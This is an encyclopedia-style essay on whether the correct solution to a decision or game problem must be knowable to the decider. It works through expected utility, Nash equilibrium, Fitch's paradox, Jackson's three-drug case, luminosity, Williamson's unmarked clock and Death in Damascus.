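# Must the solution to a decision problem be knowable to the decider?

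## What the requirement says

Decision theory studies how a person with given beliefs and aims ought to choose among the available courses of action. Game theory studies the same question when the result also depends on what other people choose. Writers in both fields often assume that the person facing such a problem must be able to know that the correct answer is correct. Some state this as a premise, and others rely on it in passing. Game theorists have used it to defend Nash equilibrium, the best-known account of rational play, and philosophers have used it to argue against the view that a person ought to do whatever will in fact turn out best. It also underlies the idea that a rational choice should still look right to someone who has settled on it.

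Different writers have meant different things by the assumption that the solution to a decision problem must be knowable to the decider, and an argument for one version may not support another.

### A problem with an easy answer

The decider is the person or agent who faces a decision problem. She has a list of options and can take only one. The result of an option depends partly on things outside her control, and Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, follows the usual practice of sorting these into states of nature, such as rain or dry weather. An option and a state together determine an outcome. The decider's utilities are numbers for how much she values each outcome, and her credences are her degrees of belief in the states, on a scale from 0 to 1.

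The standard theory ranks options by expected utility, an average of the utilities that an option might bring, weighted by the decider's credences. If the states have credences p1 to pn, and the option would bring utilities u1 to un in them, then

EU = p1 × u1 + p2 × u2 + … + pn × un

and the decider ought to take an option whose expected utility no other option exceeds.

Umbrellas are the stock illustration. Hansson uses one, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Suppose the decider gives rain a credence of 0.3 and values the outcomes like this:

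| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The first sum is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7 and the second is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should take the umbrella. With these utilities, taking it has the higher expected utility whenever her credence in rain is above 2/9, or about 0.22, so it makes no difference if she is unsure whether her credence is 0.3 or 0.28.

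A solution is sound, as the term is used here, if it is what the decider rationally ought to choose, whether or not anyone knows it. Taking the umbrella is sound in this case, and the decider can know that it is, because she knows what she cares about and roughly how likely she thinks rain is, and the arithmetic takes a minute. With less information, she would find it harder to know which choice is sound. Hansson mentions leaving his umbrella at home one morning when he knew little more than that the probability of rain lay between 5 and 99 per cent. On the utilities in the table, the bottom of that range favours leaving the umbrella and the rest favours taking it, so further arithmetic can't settle which to choose.

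A solution can include more than one option. Hansson gives the example of a voter who values two candidates at 15 each and a third at 5. She may vote for either of the first two, so the solution is the pair. To know the solution, she has to know that both are permissible and that the third is not.

### Games and knowledge

In a game, the decider is one of several players, and the other players' choices take the place of the weather. A pure strategy specifies what a player does at every point where she has to choose. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, such as tossing a coin and going left on heads and right on tails. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that theorists propose solutions to games either to recommend how the players should choose or to predict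 how they will. Soundness applies to solutions meant as recommendations.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player would gain by changing only her own strategy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting a deer, which takes two to catch, or settle for a hare. A shared deer is worth 2 to each of them, a hare is worth 1, and hunting the deer alone is worth 0. Both hunting the deer is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched alone would drop from 2 to 1. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0.

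Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better to show the other side. The equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which each player shows heads or tails with equal probability. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, each player then averages 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

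What the players know about one another also matters. Something is common knowledge among them if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two hunters who have each read the same notice alone both know its contents, but neither knows that the other has read it. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, reports the philosopher David Lewis's account of how people with finite minds can reach common knowledge through public events. If something unmissable happens while two people are looking each other in the eye, each has reason to believe that it happened and that the other noticed it too.

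Knowledge implies truth. A decider who makes a multiplication error and concludes that she should leave the umbrella may be confident, but she does not know that leaving it is sound, because it isn't. Game theorists usually assume a stronger kind of knowledge, which requires people to know more about their own minds than they often do. *On definitive solutions of strategic games* (Artemov 2013), for example, adopts the standard logic S5, in which a player who knows something also knows that she knows it, and a player who does not know something knows that she does not.

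### The conditional

With these notions in hand, the requirement comes to this:

If x is the sound solution of problem D, then the decider in D can know that x is sound.

The requirement can be written S → ◇KS, where S means "x is sound", K means "the decider knows that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". Theorists mostly use the contrapositive to rule out candidate solutions. If the decider could not know that x is sound, then x is not the sound solution, whatever other reasons favor it.

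The decider in D must be able to know the solution on the evidence she has in D. It is not enough that a theorist could work it out years later, or that a bystander with better information could know it. If she could ring the weather service first, ringing would be another option and she would face a different problem. The requirement is a conditional, and it leaves open whether D has a sound solution. Sugden similarly points out that when a game has just one Nash equilibrium, we can conclude that the equilibrium is the solution only if we add the premise that the game has a unique solution.

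For games, the requirement can mean that each player must be able to know that her own part of the solution is sound, or that she must be able to know the whole profile. Artemov calls a profile a solution of a game if the game's description implies that the players play it, and a definitive solution if the description also implies that every player knows this. A game can have a solution without having a definitive one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both are rational and neither knows that the other is, both defect. Mutual defection is then the solution, but neither player knows what the other will do. Each can still know that defecting is right for her, so the solution meets the first version of the requirement but not the second.

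### Five readings

Accessibility is the conditional taken at face value and applied to one decider and her own options. It requires that she be in a position to know which option is sound, and adds nothing else to soundness. The umbrella case and the Prisoner's Dilemma just described both meet this requirement.

Stability concerns the decider's knowledge of a different fact, namely what she is going to do. On this reading, an option has to stay sound once she knows that she will take it. Knowing that she will carry the umbrella gives her no information about the weather, so her reasons stay the same after she decides. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, by contrast, a man's decision to go to either of two cities is evidence that Death is waiting for him there.

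Publicity requires each player's part to stay sound when all the players know the theory and expect one another to follow it. Suppose a theory recommends the deer to the first hunter and the hare to the second. If the first hunter knows the theory, she expects to hunt the deer alone and get 0, so she does better to take a hare. A theory that sends both after the deer meets the requirement, and so does one that sends both after hares, so publicity can rule out some recommendations without leaving only one. The requirement is closely related to Nash equilibrium. According to *Language-based Games* (2013), equilibrium in effect imposes the stringent condition that each player assess her choice as if it were common knowledge.

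Deducibility also restricts where the knowledge can come from. The players must be able to derive the solution from the description of the game and stated assumptions about rationality, as Nash asked in his 1950 dissertation. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two options and want only to match, and nothing in the game favours one way of matching over the other. A friend they both trust announces to them together that they will both choose the first option. Each can now know that their own part of the solution is sound, and it stays sound when everything is openly known to both. But they learned this from the friend and could not have worked it out from the payoffs.

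Computability requires that the decider can reach the solution by a finite mechanical computation. This is a real constraint only for whole classes of problems, because for any single problem with a short list of options, some trivial program prints the right answer. The difficulty is having one method that works across the class and knowing that it does. A decider can also reach an answer without knowing that it is sound. Someone who always takes the first option on the list will take the umbrella if it is listed first, without learning why she should.

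### What a decider can know and what she does know

Three other claims sound much like the requirement. One is that the decider does know the solution. Someone who never does the umbrella sum does not know that taking the umbrella is sound, though she could. Yet a short proof that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963 shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the argument to Alonzo Church, who passed it to Fitch in 1945 as the anonymous referee of a paper.

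The proof starts from the claim that every truth is one that somebody can know at some time. If p is true and nobody ever knows it, then "p is true and nobody ever knows it" is also a truth, so somebody can know it. But anyone who knew it would know p, and would also know that nobody ever knows p. Since knowledge implies truth, nobody would know p, which is a contradiction. The starting claim therefore rules out unknown truths, which means that every truth is one that somebody does know at some time, and that is absurd. Philosophers disagree about whether the proof contains a mistake and, if so, where.

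The requirement avoids the collapse because it covers only truths of the form "x is sound", and "x is sound and nobody knows it" is not of that form. The proof is still a reason not to defend the requirement on the general ground that all truths can be known. It also suggests how the requirement could run into trouble. If there were a problem in which x is sound only as long as the decider does not know that it is, she could never know x to be sound, and the requirement would imply that x is not the solution.

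A second claim, that the decider can know which option will turn out best, is different from the requirement, as the umbrella case shows. The decider thinks it will probably stay dry, and if it does, leaving the umbrella brings 10 and taking it brings 8. So she can know that taking the umbrella is the sound choice while thinking that leaving it will probably turn out better. Some philosophers reply that she ought to do whatever will in fact turn out best. On that view she often cannot identify the sound option, so they have to reject either the requirement or the view.

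The requirement also does not imply that the decider can know what she will do. She can know that taking the umbrella is sound and then forget to take it. Some philosophers go further and doubt that a person can sensibly deliberate about doing something she already knows she will do. Stability is compatible with that doubt, since it concerns only what would be sound if she did know what she will do.

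### Ideal deciders and actual ones

"Can know" also leaves open how good a reasoner the decider is. Game theorists tend to have an ideal reasoner in mind. Sugden lists, as one of their standard assumptions, that every logical or mathematical theorem anyone can prove about a game is common knowledge among its players. Chess players who met that standard would know every such theorem about chess, a game that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as far too complex to model explicitly.

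The answer can depend on which decider one means. Suppose somebody has ten seconds and no computer, and may bet that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is even, bet that it is odd, or decline. A correct bet brings 10, a wrong one brings 0, and declining brings 6. An ideal reasoner works out the digit and bets accordingly. An ordinary person who has no idea gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so either bet has an expected utility of 5 and declining is better.

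If rational credences must respect every mathematical truth, as idealised versions of the theory assume, the sound choice for her is the correct bet, and she cannot know which bet that is. The requirement then holds for the ideal reasoner but fails for her. If her credences may reflect the limits of her arithmetic, the sound choice is to decline, and she can easily know this. A defence of the requirement that succeeds for ideal reasoners therefore does not extend to people unless the standard of soundness is also adjusted to their limits.

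## Whether a decider must be able to tell what she ought to do

The usual defence of accessibility starts from what a theory of choice is for. A decider turns to a theory because she wants to settle what to do, and a correct answer that she could never recognise as correct would not help her. Philosophers call this a demand for guidance. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The solution to a decision problem is what the decider ought to choose.
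2. She ought to choose an option only if she can choose it for the reason that it is sound.
3. She can choose it for that reason only if she can know that it is sound.
4. So she can know that the solution is sound.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion covers every problem that has a solution, so a single exception would show that a premise is false. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, collects several statements of the demand behind the argument. Allan Gibbard complains that a theory on which right acts depend on unknown facts offers nothing to people who know they lack those facts. James Pryor makes a parallel point about belief, that a person can use a rule of the form "in circumstances C, believe p" only if she can tell when she is in C. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, writes that a guide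 to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind".

### Three drugs

The case that has persuaded the most people is also Jackson's. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it, an outcome worth 90. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely, which is worth 100, and the other would kill him, which is worth 0. The doctor cannot find out which is which.

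| | B is the cure (0.5) | C is the cure (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Objectivists think that a person ought to do whatever will in fact turn out best. On their view, the doctor ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, but she cannot know which one that is. She does know that she ought not to give A, since A is certain not to be the best. Yet almost everyone thinks she should give A, and that a doctor who gambled on B would be reckless even if the patient recovered.

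Expected utility recommends A, the answer people want, and the doctor can know that it does. She doesn't need a precise credence to know this. If she gives B a probability p of being the cure, B has an expected utility of 100p and C has one of 100(1 − p), so A has the highest expected utility whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. This is the main reason the guidance argument has moved people from objectivism to expected utility.

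Objectivists can reply that a criterion of right choice need not be a procedure for choosing. The criterion is what makes a choice right, and the procedure is how the decider should choose. Srinivasan notes that consequentialists have proposed procedures ranging from everyday moral rules to calculations with probabilities. The doctor's criterion could be the best outcome, and her procedure maximising expected utility. The procedure also does well by that criterion in the long run. A doctor who treats a hundred such patients with A produces a total of 9,000, while one who guesses between B and C can expect about 5,000.

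The reply is coherent, but it has the odd result that the doctor is certain she is breaking the criterion each time she follows the procedure. If the solution is whatever meets the criterion, premise 1 is true only in a sense of "ought" that has little to do with her question of what to prescribe. If the solution is what the right procedure recommends, premise 1 holds in the sense that the rest of the argument needs, but this leaves open whether she can always tell what the procedure recommends.

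### What she can do

Premise 2 gets much of its appeal from the principle that "ought" implies "can". A person has no duty to lift a boulder that is too heavy for her. If that is because she could not act on such a duty, then perhaps a decider has no duty that she cannot identify, for the same reason.

But "can" has several senses. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* discusses someone whose phobia keeps her from entering the water to save a drowning child. In a weak sense she can save the child, since her arms and legs work, but in a stronger sense she can't. *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’? (2004)* reports that participants in these disputes rarely reject the principle outright. They usually say that the arguments for it establish only a fairly weak form, which doesn't support the conclusions their opponents draw from it.

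Frances Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, relies on a strong form. Howard-Snyder's example is a beginner playing chess against the world champion. Some sequence of legal moves would beat him, given how he would in fact respond, and nothing prevents her from making any of those moves. But she cannot beat him, because she doesn't know which moves they are. By the same reasoning, the doctor cannot bring about a complete cure, even though one of her bottles would do it, so she has no obligation to.

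An objectivist can answer that this depends on how one describes the act. If B is the cure, the doctor can give B, and giving B is curing the patient. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, defines a sense of "can" that fits this answer. A person can do something if some decision available to her would result in her doing it, and a decision is available if she would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. With the right beliefs, the doctor would pick the cure and the beginner would play the winning moves. In this sense the beginner can win too, provided that one decision can cover the whole list of moves.

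Howard-Snyder is right that people who say the beginner can't win clearly mean something stronger than this. But the stronger sense of "can" already includes knowing how to bring about the result. Someone who thinks the doctor ought to give the cure, whichever it is, will accept "ought implies can" only in the weaker sense. The chess example is therefore better at explaining what defenders of accessibility believe than at persuading anyone who doubts them.

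Roy Sorensen doubts that a decider must be able to tell what she ought to do. In *Unknowable Obligations* (1995), he describes a person who has two buttons and can't tell which would save a city and which would destroy it. He says she ought to press the one that saves the city, though she can only guess which it is. It is easy to agree with him, partly because expected utility permits her to press either button and so doesn't conflict with his verdict. If a third button is certain to save nine-tenths of the city, the case has the same structure as the three drugs case. Pressing either of the first two buttons now looks reckless, and "press the one that saves the city" sounds like a description of what would be best rather than advice.

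Some philosophers use guidance to support "ought implies can". They argue that obligations must be able to guide people and that impossible obligations could not, so there are none. Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, denies that obligations must be able to guide people. Suppose a nurse must give morphine to a patient who is in extreme pain. If she isn't in a position to know that the pain is extreme, the obligation cannot guide her, but she may still have it. Hughes adds that if an obligation already fails to guide someone because she lacks knowledge, the need for guidance is no reason to insist that she be able to fulfil it. In *Guidance, Obligations and Ability* (2018), he argues that the case from guidance fails even on its most plausible interpretation.

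The two principles may not even be compatible. Perspectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on the information within her perspective, and many of them appeal to the idea that norms must be able to guide us. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* distinguishes two ways of understanding that idea and argues that anyone who accepts "ought implies can" should reject the one perspectivists need.

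### Choosing for a reason

Premise 2 also requires that people be able to act for the reason that their choice is sound. Someone who takes an umbrella because it will probably rain is acting on a consideration that makes her choice sound, but she need not have thought about soundness at all. Bernard Williams held that if something is a reason for acting, people must sometimes act for that reason. This is plausible, but it does not follow that people must also be able to act for the further reason that their choice is sound.

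Srinivasan shows that a decider might be in a position to know every fact that counts as a reason for her, but not always in a position to know what those reasons together support. Suppose someone choosing between two jobs knows every point in favour of each but can't tell which set of points is slightly stronger. If the first job is in fact slightly better supported, she can take it for exactly the reasons that support it and still not know that it was the sound choice. Premise 2 is most plausible if it requires only that the decider can act on the considerations that make an option sound, but on that reading premise 3 is false.

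A defender may insist that the decider must respond to soundness itself, since otherwise she is right partly by luck. Hughes thinks this requires knowledge. On his view, a fact guides a person only if it is among her own reasons for acting, which requires that she know it. For example, someone may refuse to bet against China topping the next Olympic medal table because, for all she knows, it will. Even if China does top the table, she was guided by her uncertainty and not by the future result. Hughes earlier argued against the link between knowledge and reasons, but says he has since changed his mind.

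Holly Smith, in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* (2012), sets a lower standard for when a person can use a principle. In the basic sense, she can use it if she would derive an instruction from it given her beliefs, true or false. So a doctor who wrongly believes that B is the cure can use the principle "give the best drug", even though she will kill her patient by giving B.

Srinivasan suggests an intermediate standard, on which guidance may need only a good estimate of what a rule requires. An example is the rule that a person with a ticket in a fair lottery ought to buy a Ferrari today if and only if her ticket will win tomorrow. She cannot know today which choice obeys the rule, but she knows that not buying very probably does, and it seems natural to say that the rule guides her.

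The three-drug case shows that an estimate alone is not enough. If the doctor only wants to maximize her chance of giving the best drug, she will choose B or C, which each have a one-half chance of being best, over A, which has none. She also has to weigh how bad each mistake would be, which means calculating expected utility.

### Options she can be sure of

Calculating expected utility requires a list of options, and what belongs on the list depends on what the decider knows. Schwarz describes someone who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Let her credence that it is a blueberry be 0.2, and let eating a blueberry be worth 1, poisoning −10 and leaving the berry alone 0. Eating the berry has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7.8, so she should leave it. Suppose it is in fact a blueberry. Then "eat a blueberry" truly describes something she can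 do. If that goes on the list, its expected utility is 1, because eating a blueberry poisons nobody, and according to the theory she should do it.

The doctor example raises the same difficulty. The option "give whichever drug cures" would have an expected utility of 100, higher than drug A's. Expected utility favours A only if that option is excluded.

One proposal is that an option must be something the decider is certain she can do. This rules out eating a blueberry. It doesn't rule out giving whichever drug cures, since the doctor is certain that one of the choices open to her would do that. A better proposal is that an option must be something the decider can become certain she is doing merely by deciding to do it. This rules out giving whichever drug cures, because the doctor could not become certain, just by deciding, that the bottle in her hand held the cure.

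Taken strictly, though, this leaves very few options. People are not quite certain that their arms will go up when they decide to raise them. The theorist can't ignore this small doubt, since "raise my arm" would then look attractive just because only someone who isn't paralysed can do it. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2024), describe a man who bends down to pick up $100 from the pavement, puts his back out and spends three days in hospital. He wrongly thought that picking up the money was one of his options.

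Brian Hedden and others therefore identify options with decisions. The man could at least decide to pick up the money. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, defends a version of this view in which a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. An option must be available both in fact and from the decider's point of view, and few outward acts are sure to be both. Mullen holds that a decider who cannot carry out the best option in full ought to do as much of it as she can.

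Schwarz doubts that moving from acts to decisions solves the problem. An expert marksman adjusting his aim to the wind chooses among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. He controls these positions, but he could not list them or say which one he has decided on. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. Schwarz concludes that a theory should represent choices by special items that match the available decisions one to one without describing them in terms the decider would recognise. If Schwarz is right, the marksman can make the sound choice without being able to say, even to himself, what it was.

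He also questions why anyone thought certainty was necessary. Decision theory has to work from the decider's own perspective, so its recommendations should not vary with facts about her surroundings that make no difference to her beliefs. But her beliefs and desires are part of that perspective, and she can be unsure what they are.

### Luminosity

If a decider can be unsure of her own beliefs and desires, expected utility may be no more knowable than the best outcome. Timothy Williamson gives the general argument for this. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, a person is in a position to know that it does, and argues that no condition of any interest is luminous, not even feeling cold.

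Suppose someone feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one moment to the next, until by noon she doesn't feel cold at all. Throughout the morning she attends carefully to whether she feels cold. Hughes sets out the argument with two premises:

- If she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she does.
- If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.

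The first premise holds if feeling cold is luminous. The second rests on knowledge having to be safe from error. If she had stopped feeling cold by the next moment, she would still have been almost as confident that she was cold, and she would have been wrong. Her confidence a moment earlier would therefore have been right only by luck. But together the two premises imply that she feels cold at the second moment, then at the third, and so on up to and including noon, when in fact she doesn't feel cold. Williamson concludes that the first premise is false.

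Some critics of the argument deny that knowledge needs such a margin of safety. Others think that feeling cold is too closely tied to believing that one feels cold for the belief to lag behind. A third group suspects that the argument is a version of the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Hughes replies, following Williamson, that the argument also works for conditions with sharp boundaries. Srinivasan points to psychological evidence that people make mistakes about their own experience even when they reflect in good conditions, and says that she sometimes cannot tell whether she is angry or merely annoyed. The case is even easier to make for credences because, as Isaacs and Levinstein remark, nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

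Suppose the doctor receives reports one by one, each making it slightly more likely that B is the cure. Drug A remains the sound choice until her credence in B reaches 0.9. Just before that point, she cannot know that A is sound, because she can't distinguish her situation from one in which B is the sound choice. If Williamson is right, this case refutes the claim that accessibility holds for all problems. Game theorists usually adopt the logic S5, which rules out such cases by assumption.

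The doctor loses almost nothing here by choosing wrongly. At a credence of 0.899, A is worth 90 and B is worth 89.9. One could hope that choosing wrongly hardly matters whenever the decider can't tell what the solution is.

### The unmarked clock

In a second example of Williamson's, it matters a good deal. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. The decider looks at it from a few feet away. If the hand is at n, her evidence is that it is at n − 1, n or n + 1, each equally likely. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins 1 if the number is odd and loses 1 if it is even.

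| Position of the hand | Positions she cannot rule out | Chance of "odd" | Expected utility of betting | Result of betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 | −1/3 | wins 1 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 2/3 | +1/3 | loses 1 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 1/3 | −1/3 | wins 1 |

When the hand is at an even number, two of the three positions she can't rule out are odd, so her evidence favours the bet. When it is at an odd number, two of the three are even, so her evidence is against the bet. So if she bets whenever her evidence favours "odd", she bets only when the hand is at an even number, and she loses every bet.

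She also cannot tell that betting is sound. With the hand at 20, expected utility favours the bet, but for all she knows it is at 19 or 21, where she should decline. On her evidence, the chance that betting is sound is only 1/3. With the hand at 19, she should decline, but the chance on her evidence that declining is sound is again 1/3. At every position on the clock, the sound choice is one she has reason to think is probably unsound.

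The chance can be much lower. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, builds models in which someone knows a fact while the probability on her evidence that she knows it is as close to 0 as one likes, and he extends the result to rational action. One such model has 101 equally likely situations: one good, 99 middling and one bad. In the good situation she can rule out only the bad one, in the bad situation she can rule out only the good one, and in a middling situation she can rule out nothing. We can add a bet that wins 1 unless the situation is bad, in which case it loses 1,000. In the good situation the bet cannot lose on her evidence, so she should take it. In a middling situation its expected utility is (100 − 1,000)/101, or about −8.9, and in the bad one it is lower still. So she should take the bet only in the good situation, and even there the chance on her evidence that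 she should take it is 1 in 100.

Those who accept the model say that evidence can mislead people about anything, including what the evidence supports. The woman who bets at 20 makes the choice her evidence favours and has bad luck.

Their opponents can object that she is peculiar. She can't tell 20 from 19, yet she always bets at 20 and declines at 19. If she noticed that she was about to bet, and knew how her bets depended on the clock, she could infer that the hand was at an even number and change her mind. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* makes a related objection to David Christensen and Adam Elga, who adapted the clock to argue about rational belief. It argues that ideal agents make random errors but never systematic ones, and a decider who loses every bet she takes is making a systematic error.

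Random errors make a large difference. Suppose that when the hand is at n, it appears to her to be at n − 1, n or n + 1 with equal probability, and that she treats the apparent position and its two neighbours as equally likely. She bets on "odd" whenever the hand looks even. This happens a third of the time when the hand is even, and she loses, and two-thirds of the time when it is odd, and she wins. Over many trials she wins two-thirds of her bets, as her credences imply. She can also know that she ought to bet, as long as she knows where the hand appears to be. Williamson's side will say that appearances aren't luminous either, and that the original problem returns for fine differences between them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether her evidence is a fact about the clock or a fact about how the clock looks to her.

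In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle (2013)*, Elga responds by amending a principle about rational belief. The original principle is that, supposing a certain set of credences is the rational one, a person should adopt those credences. With the hand at 20, the rational credence in "odd" is 2/3, so the principle gives 2/3 on the supposition that her rational credences are the rational ones. But that full set of credences is rational only when the hand is at 20, so on the same supposition the number is certainly even and her credence in "odd" should be 0. Elga's amended principle is that she should adopt what those credences would become after taking into account that they are the rational ones, which also gives 0. This removes the conflict, but she still can't tell which credences are rational.

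### Weaker demands

Srinivasan concludes that, for any norm, even a competent person who knows it cannot always tell what it requires. The objection that people cannot always follow objectivism therefore applies to every rival too, and anyone who insists that norms give perfect guidance must conclude that there are none. Appealing to procedures instead of criteria does not help, because any procedure will sometimes leave people unable to tell what it requires.

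She draws a similar conclusion about blame. Some philosophers want norms to be knowable so that breaking one is always blameworthy. She imagines a man who knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities, researches both thoroughly and finds evidence that points to the wrong one. He gives to that one, so he breaks the norm, but he deserves no blame. If no norm is always knowable, any norm can be broken blamelessly in this way.

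Many defenders of guidance would accept a weaker requirement. Väyrynen's *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance* treats guidance as a matter of degree and holds that, if other things are roughly equal, an ethical theory is better the more adequately it guides people. On this approach, expected utility keeps an advantage in the three-drug case, because the doctor can follow it easily and cannot follow objectivism at all. Srinivasan warns against assuming that this advantage is general. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often know the world around them better than their own minds. If he is right, a norm about outward facts may sometimes be easier to follow than a norm about credences, though that is an empirical question.

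*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* requires only that a theory can sometimes guide action correctly, and argues that objectivism fails even this test. It argues that objectivists about action must also be objectivists about belief, and that nobody can then believe things for the right reasons, which correct guidance requires. Yet people do seem to follow objective rules in easy cases. In Srinivasan's example, someone who knows how many guests are coming to a Passover meal can follow the rule to set one more place than there are guests. The argument has to show that she isn't following the rule in the right way.

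Another response is to supply fallback rules for when the decider can't tell what the main theory recommends. Holly Smith has defended ranked lists of such rules. For the clock, a sensible rule would be to decline bets that depend on differences too fine to see. If the hand visits each position once, the woman who bets by her evidence loses 30 in total, and someone who always declines loses nothing. But being unable to tell is not a luminous condition either, so she will sometimes be unable to tell whether the fallback applies. More rules can cover more cases, but there is no reason to expect them to cover all.

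### Rationality without self-knowledge

A bolder defence concedes that people cannot always know what they ought to do but maintains that they can always know what it is rational to do. This would rescue accessibility, since a solution is sound if it is what the decider rationally ought to choose. But rationality seems to depend on evidence, and people can be wrong about their evidence. *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality* considers someone looking at a red wall. On some views of evidence, her evidence is that the wall is red, while under misleading red light it would be only that the wall looks red. If she can't distinguish the two situations, she will be certain in both that the wall is red. In the second, her certainty goes beyond her evidence. Her evidence leaves this possibility open, so it makes it somewhat likely that she is being irrational.

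It is unsettled whether, and how far, ideally rational people can be uncertain of their own rationality. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, examines this question and finds serious obstacles for theories that derive the rules of belief from the aim of having accurate credences.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a way to exploit someone who doesn't know her own credences. Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks these equally likely. One ticket pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4. Another pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. Each costs 25 cents. If her credence is 0.6, she gives the first ticket a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of paying, so she values it at 30 cents and buys it. But it can't pay, because her credence isn't 0.4. Similarly, if her credence is 0.4, she buys the second ticket, which can't pay either. She therefore loses 25 cents whatever the weather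 and whichever credence she has.

Their remedy is to calculate expected utility from the decider's credences conditional on her actual credences, utilities and available acts, even though she may not know what these are:

EU\*(a) = c(w1 | D) × u(a, w1) + … + c(wn | D) × u(a, wn)

Here c is her credence function, w1 to wn are the ways the world might be, u(a, w) is the utility of option a in w, and D is the truth about her decision situation. On this "self-confident" theory, Jane declines both tickets. In the clock case, if her credences match her evidence, her having exactly those credences implies that the hand is at 20. A self-confident decider would decline the bet on "odd" at 20, accept it at 19, and win every bet she took.

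She would also have no idea why. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that such a person might stake her life to win a nickel by betting that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in, even though she expects to die. They reply to Jackson that anyone unsure of her own credences already lacks the kind of guidance he wants, so she may as well win her bets. Their view meets Schwarz's condition that recommendations depend only on the decider's own states, but it gives her nothing she could recognise as advice.

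If a theory may use facts about the decider's credences that she doesn't know, it's unclear why it shouldn't also use her height, or every fact there is. A doctor who followed a theory that used every fact would give whichever drug was the cure. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that credences, utilities and available acts are already a standard part of decision theory, and heights aren't. They allow that a theory that used height might be better for an agent whose actions could be made sensitive to her height.

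## Choices that stop being right once they are foreseen or known

The woman at the unmarked clock could have learned where the hand was by noticing that she was about to bet. A person's own choice can be evidence about the world, and sometimes the evidence counts against the choice. Stability, the second reading of the requirement, excludes choices of this kind. The argument for it runs:

1. If an option is the solution, a rational decider can settle on it and know that she has.
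2. Once she knows this, it is part of her evidence, and she ought to judge her options on all her evidence.
3. An option that does worse than another on all her evidence is not sound.
4. So the solution must still do best when she knows that she will take it.

Carrying an umbrella passes easily, but the test becomes demanding when somebody has foreseen the choice and acted on the forecast.

### Death in Damascus

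A woman in Damascus can stay there tomorrow or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city she will choose and is already waiting there. She knows that his predictions are never wrong. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the problem into decision theory in 1978. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and making the journey subtracts 1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
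|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Go | 9 | −1 |

Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that causal expected utility weights an option's utility in each state by the decider's present credence in that state, where the states are things her choice cannot influence. Evidential expected utility instead uses her credence in each state given that she takes the option.

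Let p be her credence that she will stay. Since she trusts the prediction, p is also her credence that Death is in Damascus. Staying saves her only if he is in Aleppo, so its causal expected utility is 10(1 − p). Going saves her only if he is in Damascus, so its causal expected utility is 10p − 1. If she is certain she will stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 9. If she is certain she will go, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 10. The two options are equal at p = 0.55, where each is worth 4.5.

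At that point both options have the highest expected utility, so causal theory permits either. She can work out that the solution contains both options, but she cannot also know whether she will stay or go. If she knew that she would stay, p would be 1 and staying would no longer be part of the solution, and going would likewise drop out if she knew that she would go, because p would then be 0. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, makes the general point that in problems like this a decider cannot know both which option she will choose and that it maximises causal expected utility.

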